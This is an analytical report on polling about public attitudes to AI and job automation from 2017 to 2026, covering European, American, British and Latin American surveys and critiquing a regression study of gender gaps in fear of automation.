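Sweden was one of only three countries where more people agreed in 2024 than in 2017 that robots and AI steal jobs, and its five-point increase was the largest in the EU. Swedes' general view of robots had already worsened more than that of most other countries before 2017. Yet fewer Swedes than before expected more jobs to disappear than to appear. Saying that robots "steal" jobs expresses disapproval as well as a belief about job losses, so Swedes may have come to resent the technology more without expecting it to do more damage.

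### The years between

Two readings seven years apart cannot show how opinion changed from 2018 to 2023. Agreement that more jobs will disappear might have fallen steadily from 74% to 66%. It might also have fallen to 55% by 2022 and risen 11 points after ChatGPT's release, or risen to 80% in 2018 and fallen since. The data are therefore compatible with ChatGPT having had either a large effect on European opinion or no effect.

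A Eurobarometer on digital subjects was conducted in December 2019, in the middle of the period, but it seems to have left out both job statements. The Commission's 2024 report repeats some questions from that survey but measures the change in both statements from March 2017. The European Commission's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), a press release about what is probably the same survey, lists the environment, personal data, disinformation, digital skills and digital identity as subjects, and does not mention robots or jobs.

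### Worldwide polls before ChatGPT

In 2019 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, asked in its World Risk Poll whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Kelley and colleagues report that 41% expected it mostly to help and 30% mostly to harm. People in Asia were more favourable than people in Western countries. The Foundation ran the poll again in 2021. Both waves came before ChatGPT, so comparing them cannot show how it affected opinion.

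Kelley and colleagues also cite a 2017 consumer survey across North America, Europe and Asia in which 61% expected more automation and AI to improve society and 22% expected them to make it worse. The survey asked a different question in a different set of countries from the World Risk Poll, so it cannot be used as an earlier data point for that poll.

### Nervousness about AI products since 2021

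Ipsos has repeatedly asked people the same question. Ipsos defines artificial intelligence as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence, then asks how far people agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". The question does not mention jobs, so people who agree may be nervous about something else, such as privacy, faked videos or self-driving cars.

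Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the first wave, a survey of 19,504 people in 28 countries in November and December 2021. Ipsos' *Miradas globales de la inteligencia artificial 2023* (2023) reports the second, a survey of 22,816 people in 31 countries between 26 May and 9 June 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes the next two waves. The 2025 wave covered 23,216 people in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April.

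| Wave | Nervous | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 39% | Not asked | 52% |
| Mid-2023 | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| 2024 | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| Early 2025 | 52% | 53% | 59% |

Nervousness jumped between the first two waves, which were 18 months apart, and then stayed about level. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so the timing fits the idea that chatbots made people nervous, but two readings cannot show whether the rise began before or after the release. Ipsos first asked about excitement in 2023, so there is no similar comparison for it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that nervousness and excitement were still about equally common in 2026, and that people often felt both.

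Ipsos gives two figures for the rise in concern about AI between 2021 and 2023, 12 and 13 percentage points. Only a point or two of the rise comes from a change in the countries surveyed. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia took part only in 2021, while Ireland, New Zealand, Thailand, Singapore, Romania and Indonesia took part only in 2023. In the 25 countries surveyed both times, the average rose from 39.6% to 51.0%, or about 11 points.

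Nervousness rose in all 25 countries, most in Italy (from 26% to 50%), France (32% to 52%), Australia (51% to 69%) and Chile (36% to 54%). It hardly changed in South Africa (52% to 53%), Japan (20% to 23%) or Spain (48% to 51%). With an average of about 700 people per country, the margin of error on such a change is around five points, so nervousness may not have increased at all in these three countries.

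Optimism did not fall as nervousness rose. In the Netherlands, the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 points and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 10. In Britain, the increases were 15 and 8 points. Across all countries, the share who expected AI to change their daily life profoundly within three to five years rose from 60% to 66%. This expectation may have made people both more hopeful and more uneasy.

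India differed from the average trend twice. Nervousness about AI rose there by only five points between 2021 and 2023, though this figure is doubtful because Ipsos interviewed only online in 2021 and added other methods in India in 2023. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness rose by 14 points, the sharpest rise of any country in that year, while excitement grew by two.

### Nervousness and the fear of losing work

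In several countries the Ipsos and Eurobarometer results seem to conflict. The share of Germans who were nervous about AI products rose by nine points between 2021 and 2023, yet the share who expected a net loss of jobs was 19 points lower in 2024 than in 2017. In the Netherlands nervousness rose by 14 points and the expectation of job losses fell by 15. Fear about jobs may have fallen substantially before 2021 and then partly returned, or people may have become nervous about other things. The Eurobarometer has no 2021 reading that could distinguish between these explanations.

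Ipsos' question about work somewhat supports the second explanation. The share of workers who thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years was 36% in both 2023 and 2024, and 37% in 2025. This series begins after the jump in nervousness, so it cannot show whether workers' fear for their own jobs rose at the same time. That fear barely changed over the next two years, even as chatbots improved rapidly.

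Latin America provides a closer comparison. In the six countries there that Ipsos surveyed both times, the average share of people nervous about AI rose from 36% to 48.5%. In Latinobarómetro's data, the share who expected a robot to take their job rose by only about two points between 2020 and 2023. The dates and samples differ, but the gap of about ten points between the two increases is large. Latin Americans seem to have become much more uneasy about AI but not much more afraid of losing their own job to a robot, although Latinobarómetro's question did not cover chatbots.

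### Differences between world regions

The averages below, calculated from Ipsos' published figures, give every country equal weight and include only those that took part in both waves.

| Countries | Nervous, late 2021 | Nervous, mid-2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain, Canada, United States | 50.5% | 65.0% | +14.5 |
| Nine countries in continental Europe | 35.4% | 48.4% | +13.0 |
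| Six countries in Latin America | 36.0% | 48.5% | +12.5 |
| India, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea | 38.3% | 45.0% | +6.8 |
| South Africa and Turkey | 50.0% | 53.5% | +3.5 |

People in English-speaking countries were already among the most nervous in 2021, and the gap between them and the rest then widened. Nervousness in continental Europe and Latin America started at similar levels and rose by similar amounts. The Asian average covers a wide range, from 23% in Japan to 58% in India in 2023.

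Regions differ more in excitement than in nervousness. In 2023 the share of people who were excited about AI products ranged from 80% in Thailand to 32% in Sweden, and it was above 70% in Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey. Nervousness was slightly higher in Thailand (57%) than in Sweden (53%), and at least 37% of Thais must have been both excited and nervous. Few Swedes were excited, but they were not much more nervous than average, so the usual contrast between optimistic Asia and worried Europe is misleading.

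The World Economic Forum's headline on the first wave, *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022), attributes the regional difference to economic development. South Korea is a clear exception, since it is a rich country and 76% of people there were excited in 2023. Poland and Japan also fit the contrast poorly, because about half of people there were excited and unusually few were nervous.

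### Who is missing from the online samples

Ipsos warns that its samples in many countries are more urban, more educated or richer than the population. In 2021 this applied to 12 of the 28 countries: Brazil, Chile, China, Colombia, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In 2023 it applied to 14 of the 31, including Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore, Romania and Ireland. Most of these countries are among those where respondents were most excited about AI.

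This is because Ipsos mainly uses online panels, groups of people who have agreed to take surveys over the internet. Such panels resemble the population fairly well where nearly everyone is online, but they miss much of the rural and poor population where many people are not. Kelley and colleagues used similar panels in eight countries in 2019, and their Indian sample was 70% male with an average age of 30. They add that panel members in India are known for giving answers they think will please the researcher, which would make the country look more enthusiastic than it is.

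Having too many graduates in a sample inflates excitement considerably but hardly affects nervousness. In the 2023 wave, 59% of people with a high level of education were excited about AI products, compared with 47% of those with a low level, while 54% and 51% were nervous. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole 48-point gap between Thailand and Sweden, which is four times the difference in excitement between the education groups. But villagers who never go online may differ from city dwellers in ways that schooling does not capture, and a survey that never reaches them cannot measure how much.

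## The United States and Britain before and after ChatGPT

Ipsos' polls show that nervousness about AI rose worldwide between late 2021 and mid-2023. American data narrow the timing to less than eight months. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in mid-December 2022 to 52% in the first week of August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. More people in both the United States and Britain also feared for their own jobs, but they remained a minority.

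### The jump in Pew's series

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked about concern and excitement over AI in six survey waves. Since December 2022, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew varies the order of the first two answers so that the order doesn't favor either one.

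| Wave | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 wave began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, but it works as a pre-ChatGPT reading if most people had not yet formed a view of the chatbot. An earlier burst of publicity about AI seems to have had little effect on concern. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* dates the arrival of sentient AI as a public topic to the mid-2022 debate over LaMDA, a Google chatbot. The share of concerned respondents in Pew's surveys rose by only one point between the waves before and after that debate.

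Sampling error cannot explain the 14-point rise in the concerned share in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports on 11,201 adults. The 2026 wave had 3,488 and a margin of error of 1.8 points. Even if every wave had been that small, the margin of error on a change between two of them would be about 2.5 points. Every change in the concerned share since 2023 has been within that margin.

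Between December and August the "equally both" group shrank by ten points and the "more excited" group by five, so most of the net movement came from the middle. Pew offers no "not sure" answer to this question, and undecided people may well have picked "equally both" instead. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that when Pew does offer "not sure", the share choosing it can reach the high teens or low 20s. If many undecided people picked "equally both" in 2022, part of the jump in concern came from people forming a first opinion rather than changing their minds.

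Concern rose both among adults who had heard a lot about AI, from 31% to 47%, and among those who had heard a little, from 39% to 58%. The group that had heard a lot also grew, from 26% to 33% of adults. Because its members were less concerned than other adults at both dates, this growth alone would have slightly lowered the national figure.

In August 2023, many people who were concerned about AI in general still viewed particular uses favorably. Pew found that 49% thought AI helped more than it hurt people looking for products online, while 15% thought the reverse. But 53% said AI did more harm than good in keeping personal information private, and 10% said it did more good. The share who were not sure ranged from 35% to 49% across eight uses.

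### Age groups behind the plateau

The national figure has hardly moved since 2023, but two age groups have moved a long way in opposite directions. Pew Research Center gives these shares of people who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
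| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023 concern rose by 13 to 16 points in all four age groups. Afterwards it rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64, so the two changes roughly cancel out. Pew's commentary emphasises the rise among the young and passes over the fall, which has continued in every wave.

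Most of the rise in concern in the youngest group must have happened among people who were already adults in 2023. About a quarter of the people aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey. If the rest of the group had stayed at 42%, about 94% of these newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the average to 55%.

Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, which matters more as time goes on. Somebody who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened by 2026 would give the same answer in both years. Survey results can stay flat while concern intensifies, as happened in Latin America between 2020 and 2023.

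Expectations about jobs kept worsening during the plateau. The share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. It rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30, and from 69% to 72% among people aged 50 to 64, even though general concern in the older group fell by nine points over the same period. People approaching retirement may expect fewer jobs for others but feel less concerned about AI in their own daily lives, though Pew's figures do not test this.

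### American opinion before 2021

Pew's series starts only a year before ChatGPT. Several American surveys from 2017 to 2019 provide a longer baseline, and most of them suggest that the public was divided or undecided.

In the Center for the Governance of AI's 2018 poll, supporters of developing AI outnumbered opponents by almost two to one, while 28% were neutral and 10% did not know. A year later, according to Dreksler and colleagues, 21% of 1,501 Americans expected AI to be mostly good for society and 17% mostly bad, while 40% thought it could go either way and 13% expected equal amounts of good and bad. In a Pew survey in May 2017, 30% thought it likely that robots or computers would replace their own job in their lifetime. In 2019, about a quarter of 3,066 Americans were concerned that digital technologies would leave them unemployed within five years.

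Dreksler and colleagues give only one US result for each of these questions. The closest thing to a repeat of the 2018 question is a similar one that the sociologist Jason Jones asked every week from 2020 to 2022, with different answer options. The 2018 poll therefore cannot be the starting point for Pew's trend.

The World Risk Poll included the same question in 2019 and 2021. The share of North Americans who expected AI mostly to help people in their country fell from 41% to 33%, and the share who expected it mostly to harm them fell from 47% to 34%. Both shares fell because more people gave no opinion, so the drop in expected harm does not show growing optimism.

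Monmouth University's polls have the longest gap between them. In April 2015, 72% of Americans thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and in January 2023, 73% did. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good overall, 41% in 2023, had not changed either. Together with Pew's flat figures for 2021 and 2022, these results make a long, slow rise in worry before ChatGPT unlikely. Concern about jobs in society as a whole also had little room to rise, since nearly three-quarters of Americans already gave the pessimistic answer before most of them had heard of machine learning.

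### Fear for one's own work

Like the Latin American and European surveys, Gallup's series on workers' fears goes back to 2017. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that 22% of workers worried about this happening to their own jobs in August 2023, compared with 13% to 17% in earlier waves, including 15% in 2021.

The August poll reached only 491 workers, according to The Columbian's *U.S. workers fear tech could take jobs*. If the 2021 sample was of similar size, the margin of error on the change would be about five points, so the seven-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. Gallup found no significant rise in workers' worries about losing benefits, wages, hours or the job itself, or about their employer moving work overseas. A general loss of confidence in the economy would have raised several of these worries at once.

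Nearly all of the increase came from college graduates, among whom the worried share rose from 8% to 20%. Among other workers it stayed at about 24%. Each group is small, with perhaps 250 people, but the 12-point rise is still about twice the margin of error. The rise also makes sense because robots had threatened warehouse and assembly work for years, whereas ChatGPT could write text and computer code, which graduates do for a living.

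The polling company YouGov runs the only series in which people in both countries answer the same question about their own work. YouGov asks how worried they are that their type of work could be automated within their lifetime (*How much Brits worry about the automation of their work*). In Britain, it polls roughly 900 to 1,100 working adults twice a year. The American waves are smaller, with 460 to 568 respondents, according to Our World in Data's *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?* (2026).

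In Britain, the share who were very or fairly worried rose from 18% in 2019 to 25% in 2024 and 28% in early 2025, according to Dreksler and colleagues. In the United States, it rose from 23% in 2021 to 33% in 2024, then stood at 31% in early 2025. Over the whole period, the share rose ten points in Britain, with a margin of error of about four points, and eight points in the United States, with a margin of about six. The changes between 2024 and 2025 are within their margins of error, so they are not good evidence that worry fell in the United States or kept rising in Britain.

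These end points are too far apart to show when concern rose, but Gallup's series links the rise to the period after 2021. The levels of concern reported by Gallup and YouGov are not comparable because Gallup asks about the near future and YouGov asks about a whole lifetime, which for a 25-year-old worker may mean 40 years of employment.

A different YouGov question suggests that American workers' expectations kept worsening after the summer of 2023. YouGov's *How Americans feel about AI's role in their careers* found that 43% of workers surveyed in March 2024 thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, up nine points from June 2023. Pew's measure of general concern had already levelled off by then. Workers' answers about their industry fell between the usual answers about people's own jobs and those about the country as a whole.

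The gap between Britons' views on jobs in general and on their own jobs was especially wide in May 2023. YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics* reports that 64% of Britons expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, while 7% expected the opposite. Among workers, 62% expected a net loss, but 59% thought that humans would still mostly be doing jobs like theirs in 30 years, and only 14% were worried about what AI would do to their current job. In 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* found that about six in ten people in the UK expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. The pollsters and wording differ, but the two results show no sign of a large change.

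YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that in May 2026, half of Americans were very or somewhat worried about AI's effect on jobs that they and their families depend on. Quinnipiac's figure two months earlier was 30%, but it covered only workers' own jobs.

### The British government's trackers

Two British government surveys each cover part of the period around ChatGPT's release. One, the business department's tracker, ran from 2019 to 2022. Dreksler and colleagues describe a small shift over those years towards more positive views of AI's increasing use. British opinion was therefore improving slightly, if it was changing at all, before ChatGPT's release.

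The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, ran the other survey. *Public attitudes to data and AI* covers the survey's first three waves, which reached 4,250 adults online in November and December 2021, 4,320 in June and July 2022, and 4,225 in August 2023. In each wave, interviewers also telephoned about 200 people who rarely use the internet, and CDEI reports their answers separately. The comparison of how people expected AI to affect society starts with the second wave.

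| Answer | June–July 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of AI | 89% | 95% |
| Could explain it at least partly | 56% | 66% |
| Expect a negative impact on society | 20% | 25% |
| Expect a positive impact on society | 17% | 14% |

The rise in British pessimism is about a third as large as the rise in concern that Pew measured in the United States, but the two surveys' questions differed too much to show that the British reacted less. CDEI asked people for a prediction on a scale from 0 to 10, which has several middle values, while Pew asked them to weigh concern against excitement. Ipsos asked the same question in both countries, and nervousness rose at least as much in Britain as in the United States.

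CDEI asked only people who had heard of AI about its impact, and that group grew between the waves. But people who had newly heard of AI made up only about 6% of the group in 2023. If the pessimistic share of the rest had stayed at 20%, nearly all the newcomers would have had to be pessimistic for the overall share to reach 25%, so people who already knew of AI must have become more pessimistic.

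The tracker's balance between optimists and pessimists is less trustworthy than its trend. CDEI counts scores of 0 to 3 as negative, 4 to 7 as neutral and 8 to 10 as positive, so a score two points below the midpoint counts as pessimism but a score two points above it counts as neutral. In May 2023 the Office for National Statistics asked much the same question but split the scale evenly around 5. Dreksler and colleagues report that 41% of responses were positive and 27% negative. Whether British optimists outnumbered pessimists in 2023 depends largely on how analysts divide the scale.

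CDEI also asked people for one word describing how they felt about AI. "Scary" and its synonyms came first in both waves, and their lead over the next word grew from fewer than 100 mentions to more than 180. In 2023, 423 of the 3,453 people who gave a usable answer chose "scary", compared with 53 each for "excited" and "good". "Scary" was the most common word even among people who expected AI to benefit society.

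When CDEI asked about the greatest risks, 45% included job displacement among their three choices, more than chose any other risk. In response to another question, 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on job opportunities for people like them, and 22% expected a positive one.

The government published the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024, based on more than 5,000 respondents. Its conclusion, quoted by Trendall (2024) in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, was that concerns dominate the public's view of AI, so the jump in concern in 2023 had evidently lasted.

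### Weekly and daily measurement

Jones' surveys of American support for AI development are the main attempt to track changes between yearly surveys. Each week, he asked people how far they opposed or supported developing AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 82 weeks, the average never fell below the midpoint of 4 (Jones 2026, *Support for AI Development*). In April 2022 it was 4.48.

He then stopped, and his daily series began in April 2024. Neither series covers the release of ChatGPT or the months when the share of concerned respondents in Pew's surveys jumped, so they cannot show whether opinion changed within a few weeks or gradually over the first half of 2023.

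For the daily series, a program recruits 11 people every day from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" from −3 (strongest disagreement) to +3 (strongest agreement). By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part. The average rating fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30.

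Jones gives each of those figures a margin of only about 0.05, which looks too small. Thirty days bring in about 330 people, and the scatter of the daily results implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of roughly 1.7. The margin should then be

$$1.96 \times \frac{1.7}{\sqrt{330}} \approx 0.18$$

Average support fell by 0.53 between the two periods. This is twice the margin of error for the change, about 0.26, so the evidence supports a real decline. Average support is still above zero, however, and Jones rejects the idea that the change was extreme.

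The line that best fits the data shows support rising by 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025, then falling by 0.98 points a year. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and the turning point could plausibly be five weeks earlier or later. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling from April to August 2025, also describes Americans as increasingly negative about AI's effect on the world. But Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which scepticism rose by eight points and excitement fell by five between December 2024 and March 2025, while Jones' line was still rising.

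This turn does not appear in Pew's yearly surveys, where concern was at 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. One reason may be that Jones' average changes when someone moves from strong to mild support, which Pew's three answer options do not capture. The age of Jones' respondents may also matter. About 41% are under 35 and only 5% are 65 or over, so his sample leans toward the people whose concern rose most in Pew's data. He also finds that older people are more supportive than younger people by a growing margin, which fits the fall in concern that Pew recorded among those aged 50 to 64. The partisan split that opened in Jones' data in late 2024 may also have contributed.

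### What people had in mind when asked about AI

People may have been thinking of older kinds of AI in December 2022 and of chatbots in August 2023, so Pew's 14-point rise may not mean that they changed their minds.

In 2021 Pew described AI to respondents as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. It dropped this description the following year, and concern rose by one point. Removing the description therefore made little difference at the time, unless a real change in opinion offset the effect.

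By the summer of 2023, people probably pictured AI differently. In CDEI's one-word question, "robot" fell from the second most common answer in Britain to the fifth. But few Americans could have been judging chatbots from experience. Dreksler and colleagues report that only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in July 2023. Most of those who were concerned about AI that summer had at most heard about ChatGPT, which is one reason to examine the news coverage.

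The AI people use has changed much more since then. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots, and roughly one in four used them daily. If concern simply followed the AI of the time, it should have changed again between 2023 and 2026, but nationally it did not. The objection could still hold if people's mental picture of AI changed only once, from robots to chatbots, and Pew's series cannot rule that out. Jones' respondents give some reason to doubt it, because their explanations include subjects missing from earlier research, such as AI's use of electricity and water and the comfort of AI companions.

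The objection is much weaker for questions about work, because several of them do not mention AI. Gallup asks about technology making a job obsolete, YouGov asks about work being automated, and worry rose on both questions. An accountant might once have associated automation with factory robots and now associate it with software that can draft a report. She has learned something about the risk to her own job, so her new answer reflects a real change in worry, even though it comes from a new idea of what machines can do.

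To track general feeling about AI over time, pollsters need to ask about specific uses so that the subject stays the same. Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?* describes a British survey that asked about 17 such uses in its first wave. Facial recognition means much the same thing to respondents from one year to the next, but the meaning of "artificial intelligence" changed between 2021 and 2023. Pew's 14-point rise in concern is therefore good evidence that Americans became more uneasy about AI as they understood it at the time, but poor evidence that they turned against the speech and picture recognition they had been asked about in 2021.

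## Whether the gender gap faded

Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that gender differences in Latin Americans' fear of automation faded after 2017. In their data the gap shrank from nearly three percentage points to less than one. But it was small from the start, the survey question changed over the same period, and the paper is inconsistent about whether women or men were more afraid. In Europe, the United States and Britain, most recent surveys still find women more worried than men. The one series that allows a direct comparison over several years, the Eurobarometer from 2012 to 2017, shows no narrowing.

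### How the regression works

A raw comparison of women and men can mislead if the two groups also differ in schooling, age or place of residence. Cremaschi and colleagues therefore used ordinal logistic regression, a method for answers that have an order but no exact distances between them. It estimates how each characteristic relates to the answer while holding the other characteristics in the model constant:

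$$\log\frac{P(Y \le k)}{P(Y > k)} = \theta_k - \mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

*Y* is a person's answer, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and *k* is a point on that scale. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of answering at or below that point. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The thresholds θ reflect how common each answer is overall, **x** contains the person's characteristics, and **β** contains a coefficient for each. Because of the minus sign, a positive coefficient shifts answers toward "strongly agree".

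The model has one set of coefficients for the whole scale. If being a woman multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.1, it must also multiply the odds of strongly agreeing by 1.1. A group that chose both extremes more often than everyone else would break this assumption, and its coefficient could then be close to zero even though its answers were unusual.

The researchers made the coefficients for each characteristic add up to zero, so each one measures a category's distance from the average of the categories. With two genders, the men's coefficient is the women's with the opposite sign, and the gap between them is twice the size of either.

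They also chose the characteristics in each model one at a time. Starting with none, they added whichever one most improved the model's predictions, and stopped when no addition helped. They judged the predictions by tenfold cross-validation, splitting the respondents into ten parts, fitting the model to nine and testing it on the tenth, and repeating this until every part had served as the test. They ran the whole procedure for each country in each wave, and once per wave for all 16 countries together.

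The procedure leaves gender out when adding it does not improve predictions for people outside the fitted sample, but gender may still have had an effect. The average country contributed about 750 respondents per wave. If half were women and three-quarters of respondents agreed, the gender gap would have a margin of error of about six points, so the procedure would often miss a real gap of three points. Gender may also be left out because another characteristic in the model already provides some of the same information.

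The claim that the gender gap faded comes mainly from the models of individual countries. The researchers describe gender as moderately important in 2017 and almost absent later. They measure importance by the average size of the coefficients, ignoring their signs, so a country where the gap reversed would look the same as one where it did not change. In the models for all countries together, the procedure kept gender in every wave.

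### The size of the gap

The women's coefficient in the pooled model was −0.074 in 2017, so the men's was +0.074 and the difference between them was 0.148. Converting this from a logarithm gives an odds ratio:

$$e^{0.148} \approx 1.16$$

The odds of a more fearful answer were therefore about 16% higher for one gender than for the other. Where three-quarters of people agree, this means about 76.4% agreement in one group and 73.6% in the other, a gap of only 2.8 percentage points.

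| Wave | Women's coefficient | Odds ratio between the genders | Approximate gap | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −0.074 | 1.16 | 2.8 points | 0.0011 |
| 2018 | −0.051 | 1.11 | 1.4 points | 0.0005 |
| 2020 | +0.028 | 1.06 | 1.4 points | 0.0003 |
| 2023 | +0.012 | 1.02 | 0.6 points | 0.0001 |

The percentage-point gaps depend on how many people agreed in each wave, and the 2018 figure is affected by the problems with that year's data. With about 6,000 women and 6,000 men per wave, the margin of error is around 1.5 points in 2017 and 1.8 in 2020 and 2023. These margins don't account for how Latinobarómetro selects households. The 2017 gap is probably real, but the gaps in 2020 and 2023 could easily be due to chance.

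The coefficients are not perfectly comparable between waves, because each year's model contains different characteristics. In 2017 the gap is what remains after allowing for trust in parliament and views of the economy, among other things. In 2020 the model left out economic views and included trust in the courts. Mutual information avoids this problem, since it takes gender and fear alone:

$$I = \sum_{g,a} p(g,a)\,\ln\frac{p(g,a)}{p(g)\,p(a)}$$

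Here *p(g,a)* is the share of respondents who have gender *g* and gave answer *a*, and *p(g)p(a)* is the expected share if gender and answers were unrelated. In that case, every fraction equals 1, so its logarithm and the total are both 0. The total rises as the actual shares move further from the expected ones.

In 2017 the result was 0.0011, which means that knowing someone's gender removed about a tenth of one per cent of the uncertainty about their answer. By 2023 it had fallen to 0.0001. Chance alone makes the measure slightly positive in any sample. With two genders, four answers and 12,100 people, the value expected from chance is 3 ÷ (2 × 12,100), or about 0.0001, so the 2023 result is what one would see if women and men had identical views.

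The significance tests show the same pattern. The probability of finding a relationship this strong by chance was below 0.001 in 2017 and 0.005 in 2018, then rose to 0.078 in 2020 and 0.643 in 2023. Gender was very weakly related to fear of automation in 2017, and by 2023 the relationship was no longer measurable.

### Which gender was more afraid

The sign of a coefficient is needed to tell who was more afraid, because neither its size nor mutual information shows this. The paper gives two incompatible readings of the sign. According to the methods section, positive coefficients mean more fear, but according to the results section, negative ones do, "because of the model structure and the use of sum-to-zero contrasts".

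On the first reading, women were slightly less afraid than men in 2017 and 2018 and perhaps slightly more afraid afterwards. On the second reading, they were more afraid at first and perhaps less afraid later. On both readings, the estimated gap changed sign between 2018 and 2020, so "faded" is not quite the right description, but the later estimates are too small to establish that women and men swapped places.

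The reason given for the second reading is wrong, because making coefficients sum to zero changes what they are measured against but cannot reverse their direction. The formula above supports the first reading if the researchers' software ranked "strongly agree" as the highest answer. It would support the second if they had left the scale in reverse order.

The paper's other results offer a way to check whether a positive coefficient means more fear. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups without using their answers about robots. In 2023, 48% of the "Disillusioned Pessimists", who distrust institutions and expect the economy to get worse, feared losing their job to a robot, compared with 45% of the "Optimistic Institutionalists". That is a difference of 0.12 in log odds. Multiplying each group's typical answers by the 2023 coefficients and adding the results gives the pessimists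 a score about 0.14 higher. This is close to the actual difference if positive coefficients mean more fear, but in the wrong direction if negative ones do.

The same calculation supports the first reading in 2018 and 2020. It is less decisive for 2017, when pessimists and optimists gave nearly the same answers, but the most fearful group that year, the "Distrustful Urbanites", also has the highest score. The calculation is rough because it uses each group's typical answers from all four waves combined and leaves out differences between countries.

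INTAL's analysis of the 2018 wave found that people with more schooling were more confident of keeping their jobs. The regression's 2018 coefficient for low education is +0.065, which matches INTAL's finding only if positive means more fear. *Trust and beliefs about robots in Latin America*, another study of that wave, found men less negative about robots than women. This gives only weak support to the second reading, because the study measured beliefs about robots in general. A woman without a paid job, for example, could dislike robots and still answer that none will take her job.

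Positive coefficients therefore probably mean more fear, and women were probably a little less afraid than men in 2017. But this reading contradicts the paper's main conclusion, that the least educated were more afraid than others. The coefficient for low education was −0.249 in 2017, −0.150 in 2020 and −0.211 in 2023, so the least educated would have been less afraid in those three waves. That would also put Latin America at odds with much of the research elsewhere, which is a reason for some caution. Only the researchers' code could show whether this reading is right.

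### The change of question

The gender gap was largest in the only wave that asked about society as a whole. It halved when the survey switched to a personal question, and reversed when the wording changed again. Gender could be related to people's views of the economy but not to their views of their own jobs, so the changes in wording could explain the whole pattern even if nobody changed their mind.

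In the 2024 Eurobarometer, the gender gap was four points on a question about society and two points on a question about people's own jobs. According to the European Commission, 68% of women and 64% of men agreed that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they create, while 65% of working women and 67% of working men said digital technologies had a positive effect on their current job. A two-point difference would be trivial in most surveys, but it is most of the Latin American gap in 2017.

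Personal questions do not always produce smaller gaps, as British figures from 2025 show below, but the gap varies more with the question than it did between waves in Latin America. Only the 2020 and 2023 waves had similar questions, and between them the gap went from about 1.4 points to 0.6, both within the margin of error. These two waves therefore give no good evidence that there was a gap in either year, or that it faded.

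### Gaps in surveys with steadier wording

The evidence for the years before 2017 is much better in Europe. Gnambs and Appel report how gender correlated with attitudes to robots in each Eurobarometer wave. A correlation of 0 would mean no difference between men and women, and the minus signs mean women were less favourable.

| Attitude | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
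| A robot assisting you at work | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| A robot operating on you | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Robots as help for elderly or infirm people | Not asked | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | Not asked | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The gender gap in general views did not change over five years, although Europeans as a whole became less positive. The gap in views on robots at work grew very slightly. Women and men became more sceptical together, so a large shift in opinion does not necessarily widen or narrow the gap between groups.

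The gap was also similar among enthusiasts and sceptics. Gnambs and Appel compared women and men near the bottom, the middle and the top of the range of opinion, and found differences of 0.25, 0.21 and 0.24 standard deviations. So the average gap is not due to a few women with extremely negative views.

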